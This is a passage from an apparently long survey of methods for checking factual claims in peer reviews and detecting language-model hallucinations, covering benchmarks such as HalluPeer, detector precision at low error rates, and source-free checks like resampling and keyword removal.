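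| Test | Whole paper | Retrieved passages | Most common label every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 claims from papers | 0.618–0.866 | 0.744–0.904 | 1.000 |
| 800 review claims, labels from replies | 0.245–0.295 | 0.234–0.324 | 0.388 |
| 800 review claims, labels from papers | 0.170–0.442 | 0.209–0.514 | 0.449 |

On claims taken from the papers, o4-mini was the most accurate model. It scored 0.866 with the whole paper, 0.904 with well-chosen passages, and 0.988 with the exact paragraph that the claim came from. The models can therefore recognize support when they are given the right passage, and a short selection may be easier for them to use than a long document.

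This test contains no false claims, so a program that accepted everything would get a perfect score. The test measures only how often a checker doubts a true statement. The researchers read 150 of these errors and found that in 83, the model had the right passage but was too strict, for instance because the passage did not repeat an exact number. In another 54, the search had missed the passage, and the remaining 13 were malformed answers.

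An editor could reduce false positives by following up only on claims labeled Not Supported. When given retrieved passages, GPT-5-mini labeled 9.5% of these true claims Partially Supported, 5.1% Not Determined, and 2.3% Not Supported. Even so, if 2.5% of the claims in reviews were unsupported and the checker labeled all of them Not Supported, only about half of the claims with that label would actually be unsupported. Real review claims are also harder to check than sentences from the paper, so the false-positive rate would probably be higher.

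Entailment models did much worse. The researchers tried three, and none had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the four labels) above 0.24. Macro-F1 is misleading for the 500 claims from papers, because only one of the four labels is ever correct there, and even the language model with 0.904 accuracy has a macro-F1 of 0.237. Accuracy is more informative for these claims. RoBERTa accepted at most 7% of the true claims, DeBERTa at most 29% and BART at most 51%.

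Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues point out that entailment models cannot output Partially Supported and accept only about 512 tokens of evidence. The missing label can't explain these failures, because the right answer was always Supported. The length limit may have cut off some evidence, but three typical passages total about 400 words, which would nearly fit. A bigger handicap with technical prose is probably that these models were trained on short, general English texts.

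### Claims from real reviews

Against labels based on authors' replies, the models with retrieved passages were right only 23% to 32% of the time, while labeling every claim Partially Supported would have been right 39% of the time. Ghorbanpour and colleagues found almost the same pattern in a smaller test with two models. Accuracy reached 90.5% on 500 claims from papers but only 19.3% to 28.7% on 150 claims from reviews, which people had labeled from the authors' replies. An editor has little reason to rely on verdicts that are wrong more than 70% of the time by the researchers' own standard, though the researchers describe these results as "practical reassurance" about the colored verdicts in their interface.

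When given the whole paper, GPT-5-mini scored 0.280 on the claims labeled from replies, slightly below its best score with retrieved passages. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues conclude that the main limit is the models' reasoning rather than retrieval. But the labels come from replies that the models were not given, so a model could judge a claim correctly from the paper and still be marked wrong.

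The labels based on the paper avoid this problem, and the best models did better on them. The same o4-mini answers scored about 0.24 against the replies and up to 0.514 against the paper-based labels. That is slightly above the 0.449 from answering Not Determined every time.

GPT-5-mini's results suggest that instructions account for some of the remaining errors. It was also one of the two models used to produce the paper-based labels, and when the two disagreed, a person chose between their labels or supplied another. GPT-5-mini's answers during labeling matched the final labels for 627 of the 800 claims (78%), but when it was tested with the whole paper, its answers matched only 38%. Since the model and the claims were the same, the gap probably has more to do with the prompts, or with how much of the paper the model received each time, than with its ability to reason.

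The paper-based labels mark 359 of the 800 claims (45%) as Not Determined, some because they concern outside facts and others because they are too vague to check. For claims like these, a checker should give no verdict, and an editor needs a subject expert or a literature search. Another 141 claims (18%) are Not Supported, which is several times Song and colleagues' rate of 2.5% to 5% for review comments that misstate the paper. The 18% is hard to treat as an error rate because the two labeling models gave the same label to just 57% of the claims before a person stepped in.

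### Are authors' replies a fair standard of truth?

Authors know their paper best and have a strong reason to point out a reviewer's mistakes. An editor who reads a reply such as "we compare with Tidewater in Appendix C" knows exactly where to look. The authors' replies also come from real disputes, so they cover the claims that matter to the people involved.

But a reply shows whether the authors accept a criticism, not whether the paper supports it. Authors want their paper accepted, so they may concede a doubtful point to please a reviewer. They may also resist a fair criticism, or ignore a false statement that does no harm. For example, if a reviewer praises "the results on CivicWire", the authors might simply thank the reviewer, and a program could read that as agreement. The most common label based on replies is Partially Supported, given to 310 of the 800 claims, and it may reflect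 the authors' tact as much as the evidence.

The two sets of labels agree on 175 of the 800 claims, or 22%. About 163 matches would be expected by chance, given how often each label appears in each set. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, is about 0.02. The authors' replies are therefore almost no help in predicting how the other procedure labeled a claim.

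The two sets of labels do not agree much more often than chance, so most of the 175 matches could be coincidences. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues treat the matching claims as a more reliable subset because the labels rest on separate evidence, but that would be reasonable only if the two sets agreed much more often.

They also report that automatic labels agreed with human ones on 90.3% of 300 claims. These claims come from the set labeled from authors' replies, and the automatic labels in the comparison have nearly the same mix as that set. The audit therefore seems to show that software and people interpret the replies in the same way, but it doesn't show that the replies are right about the paper.

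Changes to the paper may explain some of the disagreement. If a reviewer correctly complains that a comparison is missing, and the authors agree and add it, the complaint is Supported when checked against their reply but Not Supported when checked against the final version of the paper. *CLAIMCHECK* (Ou, Walden and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using only rejected NeurIPS submissions, because only the final versions of accepted papers were public. About 65% of the review claims used by Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues concern accepted papers, and the researchers do not report whether they checked the claims against the versions the reviewers had read.

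Replies are better used as leads. If the authors point to an appendix, a person or program can open it in the submitted version and check whether the comparison is there. The label then depends on the paper, and the authors have saved the checker a long search.

### Simulating the authors' reply

Authors can reply to a review only after seeing it, so *ReviewEval* (Kirtani, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a reply instead. The system turns a criticism into a question, splits the question into smaller ones, and searches the paper for answers. When it finds a relevant passage of about 400 tokens, it also retrieves the surrounding section of about 4,000 tokens, which helps when the evidence is spread over several paragraphs. A model combines the answers into a reply to the reviewer, and another step judges whether the reply supports the criticism or exposes an error in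 it.

Turning a criticism into a question works well for claims that something is missing from the paper. "Does the paper compare Kestrel with Tidewater?" directs the search to a comparison, which would refute the reviewer if found. But a question can also repeat a false name from the review. Like the question about Moses, "Are the results on CivicWire encouraging?" presupposes that the name is right, and a model might answer with the results on HarborNews.

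Kirtani and colleagues applied the method to reviews of 16 NeurIPS 2024 papers. Human reviews scored 0.90 for factual correctness, while reviews from ten combinations of reviewing system and model scored between 0.60 and 0.78. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. The scores also depend on a model's prediction of the authors' replies, and they did not compare these simulated replies with real ones. If the search missed an appendix, the model would concede a point that the real authors would have refuted.

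### Linking criticisms to the claims they dispute

A reviewer who disagrees with a paper is usually disputing something the authors wrote. Ou and colleagues built a dataset that links reviewers' objections to the text they dispute. Suppose a reviewer objects that one news collection can't show that Kestrel works on all English text. The link would lead to the sentence where the authors claim it does. An editor could then see that the reviewer has described the paper correctly, and consider whether the objection is fair.

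Researchers in AI and language processing read 60 reviews of 41 rejected papers and marked 168 weaknesses that challenged the papers' claims. They linked 120 of these to a specific target in the paper but found none for the other 48, so the lack of a link is only weak evidence that a reviewer has invented something. They also left out complaints about omissions, because a missing experiment has no sentence in the paper to link to, so the method would not cover the Tidewater complaint.

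Even experts found the linking difficult. In a pilot in which five people worked on the same reviews, the average F1 between pairs of annotators was 0.285 when only exact matches between their chosen claims counted. They agreed even less on whether a weakness was well founded, with a Krippendorff's alpha below 0.2. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and o1 all matched the experts less well than the experts matched one another. Because the experts disagreed so much, a model's low score is hard to interpret.

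Ou and colleagues also asked the models to make reviewers' criticisms more specific. The revised versions sometimes dropped line numbers and quotation marks, which made the disputed passage harder to find. This is another reason to keep the original sentence when software rewrites a review as claims.

### Looking beyond the paper

Establishing whether Tidewater is the strongest existing system requires a search of published research, so none of these checks can do it. *FactReview* (2026) describes a system that does such a search, although it checks the authors' claims instead of the reviewer's. The system extracts statements that affect a paper's contribution, compares them with related work, and can run code to test reported results. Its instructions require the model to read the relevant passage of a retrieved paper before citing it, and let it answer that the evidence is insufficient.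 The same kind of search could check a reviewer's claims about earlier research.

Another method, which takes much less work, is to list the technical terms in a review and find those that never appear in the paper. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation*, did this for 6,495 human reviews of 1,683 papers and for reviews by five language models. Their software extracted the names of tasks, methods, metrics and materials. The table gives the share of these terms absent from the paper, calculated from the ratios they report for one group of papers.

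| Part of the review | Human reviewers | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 29% | 19% |
| Strengths | 31% | 35% |
| Weaknesses | 41% | 50% |
| Questions | 39% | 41% |

This check would catch "CivicWire". But it would also flag about two in five of the terms that human reviewers use to describe weaknesses, and most of those are unlikely to be fabrications. Li and colleagues interpret them as outside knowledge or inference. For example, a reviewer who names a rival method that the authors overlooked has to use a term that isn't in the paper. Some other flags may come from synonyms or abbreviations that the authors didn't use.

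The check can also miss false claims that use words found in the paper. If the Kestrel paper mentions relation extraction when discussing earlier research, the false statement that the authors tested Kestrel on that task would pass. The Tidewater complaint would also pass, because the name appears in the paper and the error is about what the authors did with Tidewater.

Matching terms is more useful after the software has separated statements about what the paper contains from suggestions for what to add. If a review refers to "the results on CivicWire" and the paper never mentions CivicWire, that is a strong reason to look closer. A suggestion that the authors should also try CivicWire would normally name something the paper doesn't mention.

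## How well do detectors find errors planted in peer reviews?

Lin and colleagues, who built the HalluPeer test set, found that a language model trained on planted errors can find most others planted in the same way, while models that rely on a prompt alone do much worse. But the trained models did poorly on real reviewer errors. When the best of them flagged a real review, it was right only about 7% of the time, compared with 85% for a prompted Claude model.

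Planting errors avoids the labeling problem that makes tests on real review claims hard to interpret. Qiu and colleagues add that natural hallucinations are infrequent, unpredictable and costly to annotate. But results on planted errors may reflect how the sentences were altered more than how well a detector finds real mistakes. In *Mycelium*, a study of how researchers build hallucination tests, Belikova and Rykov (2026) warn that detectors that do well on synthetic errors will not necessarily do well on natural ones.

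### Building the test set

Lin and colleagues took 1,200 papers from each ICLR between 2019 and 2024 and each NeurIPS between 2021 and 2024, or 12,000 in all. These papers had 38,063 reviews containing just over a million sentences, about 27 per review.

They began with nine broad categories of error from earlier research. The examples below refer to the invented Kestrel paper, whose HarborNews dataset has 10,000 articles.

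| Category | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number | A figure differs from the source | HarborNews contains 12,000 articles. |
| Entity | A name or noun phrase is swapped or inserted | The authors test Kestrel on CivicWire. |
| False concatenation | Facts about different things are combined | The authors developed both Kestrel and Tidewater. |
| Attribution failure | The wrong source gets the credit, or none does | Kestrel's training method comes from the Tidewater paper. |
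| Overgeneralization | The claim is broader than the evidence | Kestrel works on all English text. |
| Reasoning error | The conclusion does not follow | Kestrel beats Tidewater, so it needs less data. |
| Hyperbole | An accurate point is exaggerated | Kestrel's small lead over Tidewater is a revolution. |
| Temporal | The tense, time or degree of certainty is wrong | The authors have released their code. (They only promise to.) |
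| Context-based meaning | A term is taken in the wrong sense | Kestrel's high recall shows that it memorizes articles. |

Language models then divided each category into narrower types. "Number", for instance, includes errors in years, and one type of year error is a wrong year in a citation. Three models proposed subdivisions independently, and the researchers kept a type from the main model only if at least one other model had suggested a similar one. The models also compared about 86,800 pairs of types and flagged 434 that seemed to overlap. Human experts decided which of these to merge. The final list has 205 types at the finest level, each with an instruction for producing the error.

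None of the nine broad categories is specifically for false claims that something is missing from the paper, though some of the narrower types may cover them. These claims are among the most common factual errors in Song and colleagues' data on real reviews.

To avoid reviews that were already unreliable, Lin and colleagues used a model to compare each review with the area chair's meta-review and keep those whose main points the chair had clearly adopted. This is a weak safeguard because, as they acknowledge, meta-reviews are not a factual standard.

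Next, a model labeled the role of each sentence, such as judging the paper's evaluation or its clarity, so that errors could be matched to suitable sentences. For example, a wrong number could go only into a sentence that already contained a number, preferably one about the evaluation. Another check rejected pairings that would read unnaturally. This produced more than 10 million "templates", about ten per sentence, each pairing a sentence with a type of error.

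Finally, the open model Qwen3-32B rewrote a sentence according to the instruction in its template. It then compared the two versions and discarded the new one if both meant exactly the same thing.

### Finding the altered reviews and sentences

Detectors had to decide whether a review contained a planted error, and whether a given sentence did. The published scores imply that half of the reviews and about a third of the sentences had been altered. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC; 1 is perfect, 0 is chance) for reviews from NeurIPS 2024.

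| Detector | Whole reviews | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| **Off-the-shelf verifiers** | | |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| True-NLI | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| seNtLI-style pipeline | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| RefChecker | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| **Prompted language models** | | |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-32B with retrieved passages and worked examples | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| **Models trained on planted errors** | | |
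| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.81 | 0.87 |

The off-the-shelf verifiers, which compare review text with passages from the paper, were close to chance on whole reviews. Two did somewhat better on single sentences, but even the best, HHEM, was right only 64% of the time, about as often as if it had labeled every sentence sound.

GPT-5.2 found 89% of the altered reviews, but its precision of 0.55 implies that it also flagged about 73% of the sound ones. Its F1 of 0.68 was the highest of any prompted model, although flagging every review would have scored 0.67. Llama-3.3-70B, by contrast, flagged only about 8% of the sound reviews but found just 22% of the altered ones.

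Whole reviews are harder partly because each sentence is another chance for a false alarm. On single sentences, GPT-5.2 found 73% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged about 16% of sound sentences. If a model judged 27 sound sentences separately, with a 16% chance of flagging each, it would flag at least one 99% of the time. Lin and colleagues add that one altered sentence may be easy to overlook in a long and otherwise accurate review.

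Training made a large difference. Once trained, even Qwen2.5-3B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, did better than every prompted model, including GPT-5.2. The trained Qwen3-32B found 85% of the altered reviews, and 96% of its flags were right.

Training also helped models locate the error. Prompted GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 0.58 when scored by the share of altered words it identified, and 0.46 when the start and end of the marked text had to match exactly. The trained Qwen3-32B reached 0.91 and 0.86. These scores are probably higher than an editor could expect, because the prompt specified which type of error to look for, and an editor wouldn't know that in advance.

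The gap between loose and exact scoring is small for the trained model, probably because the researchers know exactly which text they changed. Human annotators agree much less about where an error begins and ends. Belikova and Rykov took machine-written answers that several people had marked for errors and compared each person's marks with everything the others had marked. The average F1 was 0.57 when they counted shared characters and 0.07 when the boundaries had to match.

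### New conferences and new error-writers

Lin and colleagues tested whether detectors do well only because they have learned patterns specific to one conference or to the model that wrote the errors. A Qwen3-32B detector trained on NeurIPS reviews had an F1 of 0.90 on whole ICLR reviews, about the same as one trained on ICLR. A detector trained on ICLR had an F1 of 0.86 on NeurIPS reviews, compared with 0.90 for one trained on NeurIPS.

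The researchers also tested the detector on errors planted by Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B instead of Qwen3-32B. Its F1 fell by at most about two points on Mistral's errors and rose slightly on Llama's, so the detector doesn't depend on wording peculiar to Qwen.

But all three models followed the same 205 instructions, and people had written the unaltered sentences, so a detector could still rely on signs that any language model leaves when it edits human prose. ICLR and NeurIPS are also similar conferences with overlapping communities, so the results are weak evidence of how well detectors would work on reviews in medicine or history.

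### Naming an error is different from finding it

Lin and colleagues also asked models to name the type of each error. The table shows the range of F1 scores on single sentences from NeurIPS 2024 for seven prompted models and three trained ones.

| Category | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.55–0.73 | 0.85–0.91 |
| Entity | 0.33–0.41 | 0.75–0.84 |
| Reasoning error | 0.27–0.41 | 0.76–0.88 |
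| Overgeneralization | 0.19–0.26 | 0.67–0.89 |
| Temporal | 0.14–0.31 | 0.72–0.87 |
| False concatenation | 0.12–0.38 | 0.63–0.83 |
| Attribution failure | 0.13–0.23 | 0.60–0.77 |
| Context-based meaning | 0.11–0.29 | 0.71–0.84 |
| Hyperbole | 0.04–0.15 | 0.77–0.89 |

Prompted models were best at recognizing wrong numbers, with swapped names and noun phrases a distant second. They almost never recognized exaggeration. Lin and colleagues conclude that current models detect surface-level inconsistencies better than deeper distortions of meaning.

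That conclusion goes beyond what the test measured, because the prompt told the models that the sentence contained an error and asked only which of nine labels fit. A model could notice every exaggeration and still score near zero on "Hyperbole" if it labeled them all "Overgeneralization". It could also label a wrong number correctly without being able to detect that the number was wrong, by guessing that the error was in the number.

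The categories also overlap. In one of the real reviews that Lin and colleagues inspected, the reviewer wrote that a paper used the language model phi-3 when it used Phi-2. The experts labeled this error "Entity" because the two are different models, but they noted that only a digit had changed. A program that chose "Number" would have been marked wrong even if it had identified the mistake correctly.

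The scores for "Entity" therefore don't show how often a detector would catch a false dataset name such as CivicWire. To show that, Lin and colleagues would need to report, for each error type, the share of planted errors that the models found before anyone told them an error was there.

### A changed meaning is not always a false claim

A more basic problem is that the paper may still support some of the altered claims. The model that rewrote each sentence received only the sentence and an instruction, and the final check received only the two versions of the sentence. Without the paper, the check can show that the meaning changed, but not that the paper fails to support the new claim.

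If a reviewer wrote "The authors test Kestrel on HarborNews" and the model changed it to the more general "The authors test Kestrel on news articles", the new sentence would pass the check because its meaning has changed, but it would still be true. The check also treats sentences as different if they differ only in emphasis, so it would pass a change from "the writing is unclear" to "the writing is hopelessly unclear", which only replaces one opinion with a stronger one.

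Lin and colleagues do not report a human check of the planted sentences against the papers, so it is unknown how many contain no real error. A careful judge would accept those sentences and score lower, because each would count as a missed error. A trained detector's score could fall less, because its training data labels similar edits as errors and it may have learned to flag them. The labels may therefore explain part of the gap between prompted and trained models.

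### Does the detector use the paper?

Removing the source is one way to test whether a detector checks claims against it. If the detector does almost as well without the source, the text being checked must contain most of the clues.

Chundru and Biswas (*Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, 2026) ran this test on HaluEval, a widely used collection in which ChatGPT wrote the false items. They trained a classifier with the sources, then tested it with and without them. Half of the items were false, so flagging every item would again score 0.67.

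| Task | F1 with the source | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Dialogue | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Answers to questions | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| All | 0.91 | 0.82 |

Chundru and Biswas take the overall drop in score without the source as evidence that the classifier uses the source. That is convincing for summaries, where the classifier without the source scores only slightly better than it would by flagging everything. For answers to questions, it scores almost as well without the source. It may have detected implausible answers, or something in the way ChatGPT writes false ones.

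*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found a similar problem in a sample of question-answering items from the same collection. Comparing the words in the false answers with those in the correct ones was enough to give a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.98. A high score on that collection is therefore weak evidence that a detector can recognize hallucinations in general.

Lin and colleagues report no test in which the model lacks the paper under review. In their "No-Retrieval" condition, the model receives the whole paper, without a search program selecting passages first.

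This missing test matters because the trained detectors cannot have used whole papers during training. Lin and colleagues cut their training input off at 4,096 tokens, roughly 3,000 English words, including the review text and the instructions. A conference paper is usually much longer, especially with its appendices. Lin and colleagues do not say how much of each paper was left. In some training examples, the passage needed to judge the claim may have been missing, so the model could learn only from the claim's wording.

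They also compared ways to supply evidence, giving a prompted Qwen3-32B the whole paper, passages from a keyword search, or a passage chosen as ideal evidence. On single sentences, the MCC was 0.59, 0.61 and 0.60, respectively. With two other prompts, it varied by no more than 0.01. Perhaps the keyword search was already good enough, but the same pattern would appear if the model were judging mostly by how plausible the sentence sounded. Removing the paper would distinguish these explanations, which is another reason to run that missing test.

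### Recognizing machine editing instead of errors

In HalluPeer, people wrote the sound sentences and a language model wrote the altered ones. A detector could therefore score well by identifying machine-edited sentences, even without access to the paper.

Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Speech*, measured this effect in a collection of news articles built the same way. They trained classifiers to tell original articles from versions that language models had falsified. Then they tested the classifiers on true Russian articles that Gemini had rewritten without changing any facts.

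| Articles flagged as false | ReMBERT | mDeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| True, written by people | 35% | 22% |
| True, rewritten by a model | 100% | 59% |
| False, written by people | 100% | 96% |
| False, written by a model | 99% | 89% |

The classifiers ReMBERT and mDeBERTa easily separated true from false articles written by people, although those articles also differed in source and style. ReMBERT flagged every faithful machine rewrite, so it could not tell true from false on machine-written text. mDeBERTa also flagged far more true articles after the rewriting, but it still flagged false ones more often.

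The effect could be much smaller in peer reviews, because these classifiers were not given a source to check the text against, and an edited sentence in a review shows less of a model's style than a rewritten article does. Lin and colleagues could measure it by having a model rephrase error-free review sentences without changing their meaning, then counting how many the detector flags.

### Twenty real errors in 1,161 reviews

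Real reviews partly test all these concerns, because a detector can't succeed on them by recognizing sentences that Lin and colleagues' software edited. Two experts compared 1,161 reviews from NeurIPS 2024 with the papers, without seeing any detector's output, and found a hallucinated claim in 20 of them (1.7%). Lin and colleagues then ran several models on the same reviews, including models trained only on planted errors in ICLR reviews.

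| Model | Real errors found | Sound reviews flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 of 20 | 3 of 1,141 | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 20 of 20 | 376 of 1,141 | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 19 of 20 | 337 of 1,141 | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 20 of 20 | 252 of 1,141 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 16 of 20 | 264 of 1,141 | 6% |

The trained Qwen3-32B flagged 272 reviews and found 20 errors, a precision of 7.4%. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 20 reviews and was right about 17 of them, a precision of 85%.

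Lin and colleagues emphasize that the trained Qwen3-32B found every known error, but training improved detection much less on these errors than on planted ones. The comparison below uses a detector trained on ICLR reviews for both tests. Some of the false-positive rates are estimates from published precision and recall.

| Qwen3-32B on NeurIPS 2024 reviews | Errors found | Sound reviews flagged |
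|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, prompted | 61% | about 36% |
| Planted errors, trained | 85% | about 13% |
| Real errors, prompted | 95% | 30% |
| Real errors, trained | 100% | 22% |

Training helped the detector find far more planted errors and cut its false alarms on that test by nearly two-thirds. On real reviews, the trained detector found one more error than before and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. Much of what it learned was probably specific to the planted errors, although it may have received the paper in different ways in the two tests, which could explain some of the difference.

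The prompted model also found a larger share of real errors than planted ones. Perhaps some planted errors were harmless and the model was right to accept them. Or perhaps the 20 real errors were unusually obvious, since human readers had to notice them first.

### Why precision falls from 87% to 7%

On planted errors, the ICLR-trained detector had a precision of 87% for whole NeurIPS reviews. Most of the fall to 7% comes from the rarity of errors in real reviews. If a share *p* of reviews contain an error, and the detector has recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, then

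precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

In the planted test, *p* is 0.5, *r* is 0.85 and *f* is about 0.13, which gives a precision of 0.87. If only *p* changes, to the 0.017 found in real reviews, precision falls to about 0.10. A detector with the same *r* and *f* on real reviews would therefore be wrong about nine out of ten times it flagged one. The rest of the fall comes from the detector's higher false-positive rate on real reviews, 22%.

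The threshold for flagging also needs to suit the real error rate. *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of detection methods, set thresholds on subjects where models often hallucinated and then applied them to common-sense questions, where only 5 of 200 answers were hallucinated. F1 fell to 0.06, compared with 0.05 for flagging all 200 answers.

When errors are this rare, a useful detector needs a very low false-positive rate. When 1.7% of reviews contain an error, half of a detector's flags will be wrong if it flags about 1.8% of sound reviews, even if it finds every error. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 0.3% of sound reviews, while every other model in the test flagged at least 22%.

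### Which detector would help an editor more?

For most editors, Claude Opus 4.7 would be more useful than the trained detector. If checking a flagged review against the paper takes 15 minutes, following up Claude's 20 flags would take five hours and confirm 17 errors. Following up the trained detector's 272 flags would take 68 hours and confirm 20 errors. The three additional errors would take another 63 hours to confirm, or 21 hours each.

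People also tend to stop taking an alarm seriously if it is nearly always false. An area chair who checked four reviews flagged by the trained detector would most likely find no error in any of them, and might reasonably ignore the fifth.

The trained detector makes more sense where missing an error would have serious consequences, or where confidentiality rules require the software to run on the organizers' own computers. Lin and colleagues suggest using it as a first screen, with a person or a stronger model checking its flags. This would cut the number of reviews that need a closer look from 1,161 to 272. But if Claude did the checking and gave the same verdicts as before, the combined system would find the same 17 errors Claude found alone, and the only gain would be fewer calls to Claude, the more expensive model.

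The comparison rests on very few errors, so the difference in recall could be due to chance. Claude missed three errors that the trained detector found, but a split this lopsided would occur a quarter of the time even if the two were equally good at finding errors. The difference in precision is secure, because Claude's true precision plausibly lies between about 62% and 97%, and even 62% is far above the trained detector's 7%.

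It is less certain that the experts found all the errors. They found at least one error in 1.7% of reviews, while Duarte and colleagues' results imply that about a quarter of human reviews at ICLR 2021 contained at least one. Different conferences and definitions may explain some of the gap, but the experts may also have overlooked mistakes that sounded plausible, as readers generally do. If so, some of the 252 alarms counted as false would be correct, and the detector's recall would be unknown.

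A second inspection suggests that most of these alarms really are false. Lin and colleagues ran their trained detector on 13,803 NeurIPS 2024 reviews, and experts examined 200 consecutive flags. The experts were less likely to overlook an error than in the first test because each case was already flagged. They confirmed 11 of the 200 (5.5%), close to the precision in the first test.

### What the real errors look like

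Several of the 11 confirmed cases closely resemble plausible fabrications. One reviewer praised a method called "Intent-Coupled Contrastive Learning", but the paper calls it "intent-assisted contrastive learning". Both names shorten to ICL, so a reader who remembered only the abbreviation would see nothing wrong. Another reviewer said a method aims to minimize a quantity that the paper's goal is to maximize.

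In one case, a reviewer misread one word and wrongly accused a paper on games of contradicting itself. The paper compared one strategy to "maximax" (aiming for the best possible outcome) and another to "minimax" (guarding against the worst), but the reviewer read both as "minimax". The two words are related in meaning and look and sound alike, the combination that people found hardest to catch in the Moses experiments. An area chair who read only the review would have seen a precise objection with line numbers.

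Other cases are more debatable. One reviewer wrote that a paper's findings apply broadly to various domains, and the experts called this an overgeneralization because the authors had tested only image generation. An editor might see it as an optimistic opinion. The 11 cases cover eight of the nine broad categories, all but "Temporal", so those eight occur in practice. But the detector that flagged these reviews was trained on the same categories, so the cases can't show whether reviewers make other kinds of error.

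Lin and colleagues describe these reviews as human-written, but by 2024 some reviewers were using language models, which may have introduced a few of the errors.

### When the exaggeration comes from the paper

The trained detector also flagged reviewers who repeated a paper's own exaggerated claims. Suppose the Kestrel paper claims that its program "solves" named-entity recognition, and a reviewer writes, "Kestrel solves named-entity recognition." The claim is too strong, but the reviewer has reported the paper correctly, so an editor who treats it as the reviewer's error will blame the wrong person.

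The way Lin and colleagues planted errors may encourage this mistake. They created hyperbole by having a model strengthen the wording of measured sentences, so a detector trained on the results could learn that strong wording is a sign of error. It would then flag "solves" wherever it appeared, unless it also checked whether the paper's authors had used the word.

False alarms of this kind could be particularly harmful when the reviewer quotes the claim to criticize it. For example, the sentence "The authors say that Kestrel solves the task, but they test it on only one dataset" is accurate and useful. A detector that flags it because of its first half would discredit a reviewer for catching the authors' exaggeration. Lin and colleagues do not report how many false alarms had this cause.

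A checker can avoid some of these mistakes by separating the claim that the authors say Kestrel solves the task from the claim that Kestrel solves it. The checker can settle the first by searching the paper for the quoted wording. The second depends on the experiments, and if they don't support it, the editor has found a problem with the paper.

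## What can be checked without the source document?

Someone who receives a decision letter may have the review but not the paper it describes. With only the review, software can still find statements that contradict each other, estimate the uncertainty in a language model's answer, and look up references in a database. It can't establish whether the invented Kestrel paper used the HarborNews dataset or CivicWire.

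### Asking the model again

Resampling methods such as SelfCheckGPT assume that a model that has learned a fact will keep giving the same answer, while a model that is guessing will vary. Semantic entropy, a related measure, puts a number on the variation. In its simplest form, software asks a question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If every answer agrees, H is zero, and it rises as the answers scatter.

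Suppose we ask three models that don't have the paper which dataset it used to test Kestrel, and we ask each model ten times. The results are invented for illustration.

| Model | Answers | Entropy | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | CivicWire 4, DailyLedger 3, MetroPress 2, HarborNews 1 | 1.85 bits | Suspect |
| B | CivicWire 10 | 0 | Passes |
| C | HarborNews 10 | 0 | Passes |

Models B and C get the same score, even though B is wrong every time because it strongly associates CivicWire with news articles. Other measures of uncertainty have the same weakness, because the probability a model assigns to its own words and the confidence it reports when asked come from the same associations that produced the mistake.

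Resampling also requires the model and prompt that produced the text. An editor rarely has either, and a review written by a person can't be resampled. Giving the same question to a different model would only show whether that model produces the same claims.

### Taking away a clue

Changing the question may reveal an error even when the model is confident. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that had to choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The question described a musician who was associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with an act called the All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart, but the model chose Clapton. Both men were associated with the record label, and the researchers suggest that the model links it more strongly with Clapton.

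The method has two stages. The first measures how much more likely the model rates its chosen answer than the alternative, then blanks out each keyword in turn to see how much that margin changes. The second deletes an influential keyword and repeats the measurement on those that remain. If the original answer was wrong, deleting "Warner Bros. Records" should make the model rely on the clue about the All-Stars, so blanking out that clue should then have a large effect. If the answer was right, deleting the decisive clue should leave the model rating both answers about equally likely, and blanking out any other keyword should have little effect. A classifier trained on these patterns predicts whether the original answer was correct.

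The table gives the AUROC (0.5 is no better than guessing) for answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

| Questions | Keyword removal | SelfCheckGPT | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists, where the model knows the facts | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Scientists, all questions | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| General trivia | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Questions about a supplied passage | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
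| Arithmetic word problems | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

On the questions about scientists, the two consistency measures performed close to chance. Keyword removal did far better, though it had the advantage of training on labeled right and wrong answers. That training carried over to other subjects: the same classifier scored 0.93 on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings without further training. It was weakest on arithmetic. Tong and colleagues suggest that a mistake in a long calculation may come from many steps together rather than from any single word.

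Their explanation of why the method works is less certain. By their classification, misleading clues caused 57% of the errors about scientists whose facts the model knew, but only 11% of the errors on trivia, where the method did best, and 47% of those on arithmetic, where it did worst. They warn that the percentages are not strictly comparable between tests, but the classifier is probably using other signals as well.

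An editor could not apply keyword removal to a review, because it requires two candidate answers to compare, along with the model's embeddings and the likelihood of each answer. In practice, getting the embeddings and likelihoods means running an open model oneself. On the full set of scientist questions, keyword removal scored 0.79 without the scientists' profiles, while the sentence checker MiniCheck scored 0.99 with them.

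### Polling several judges

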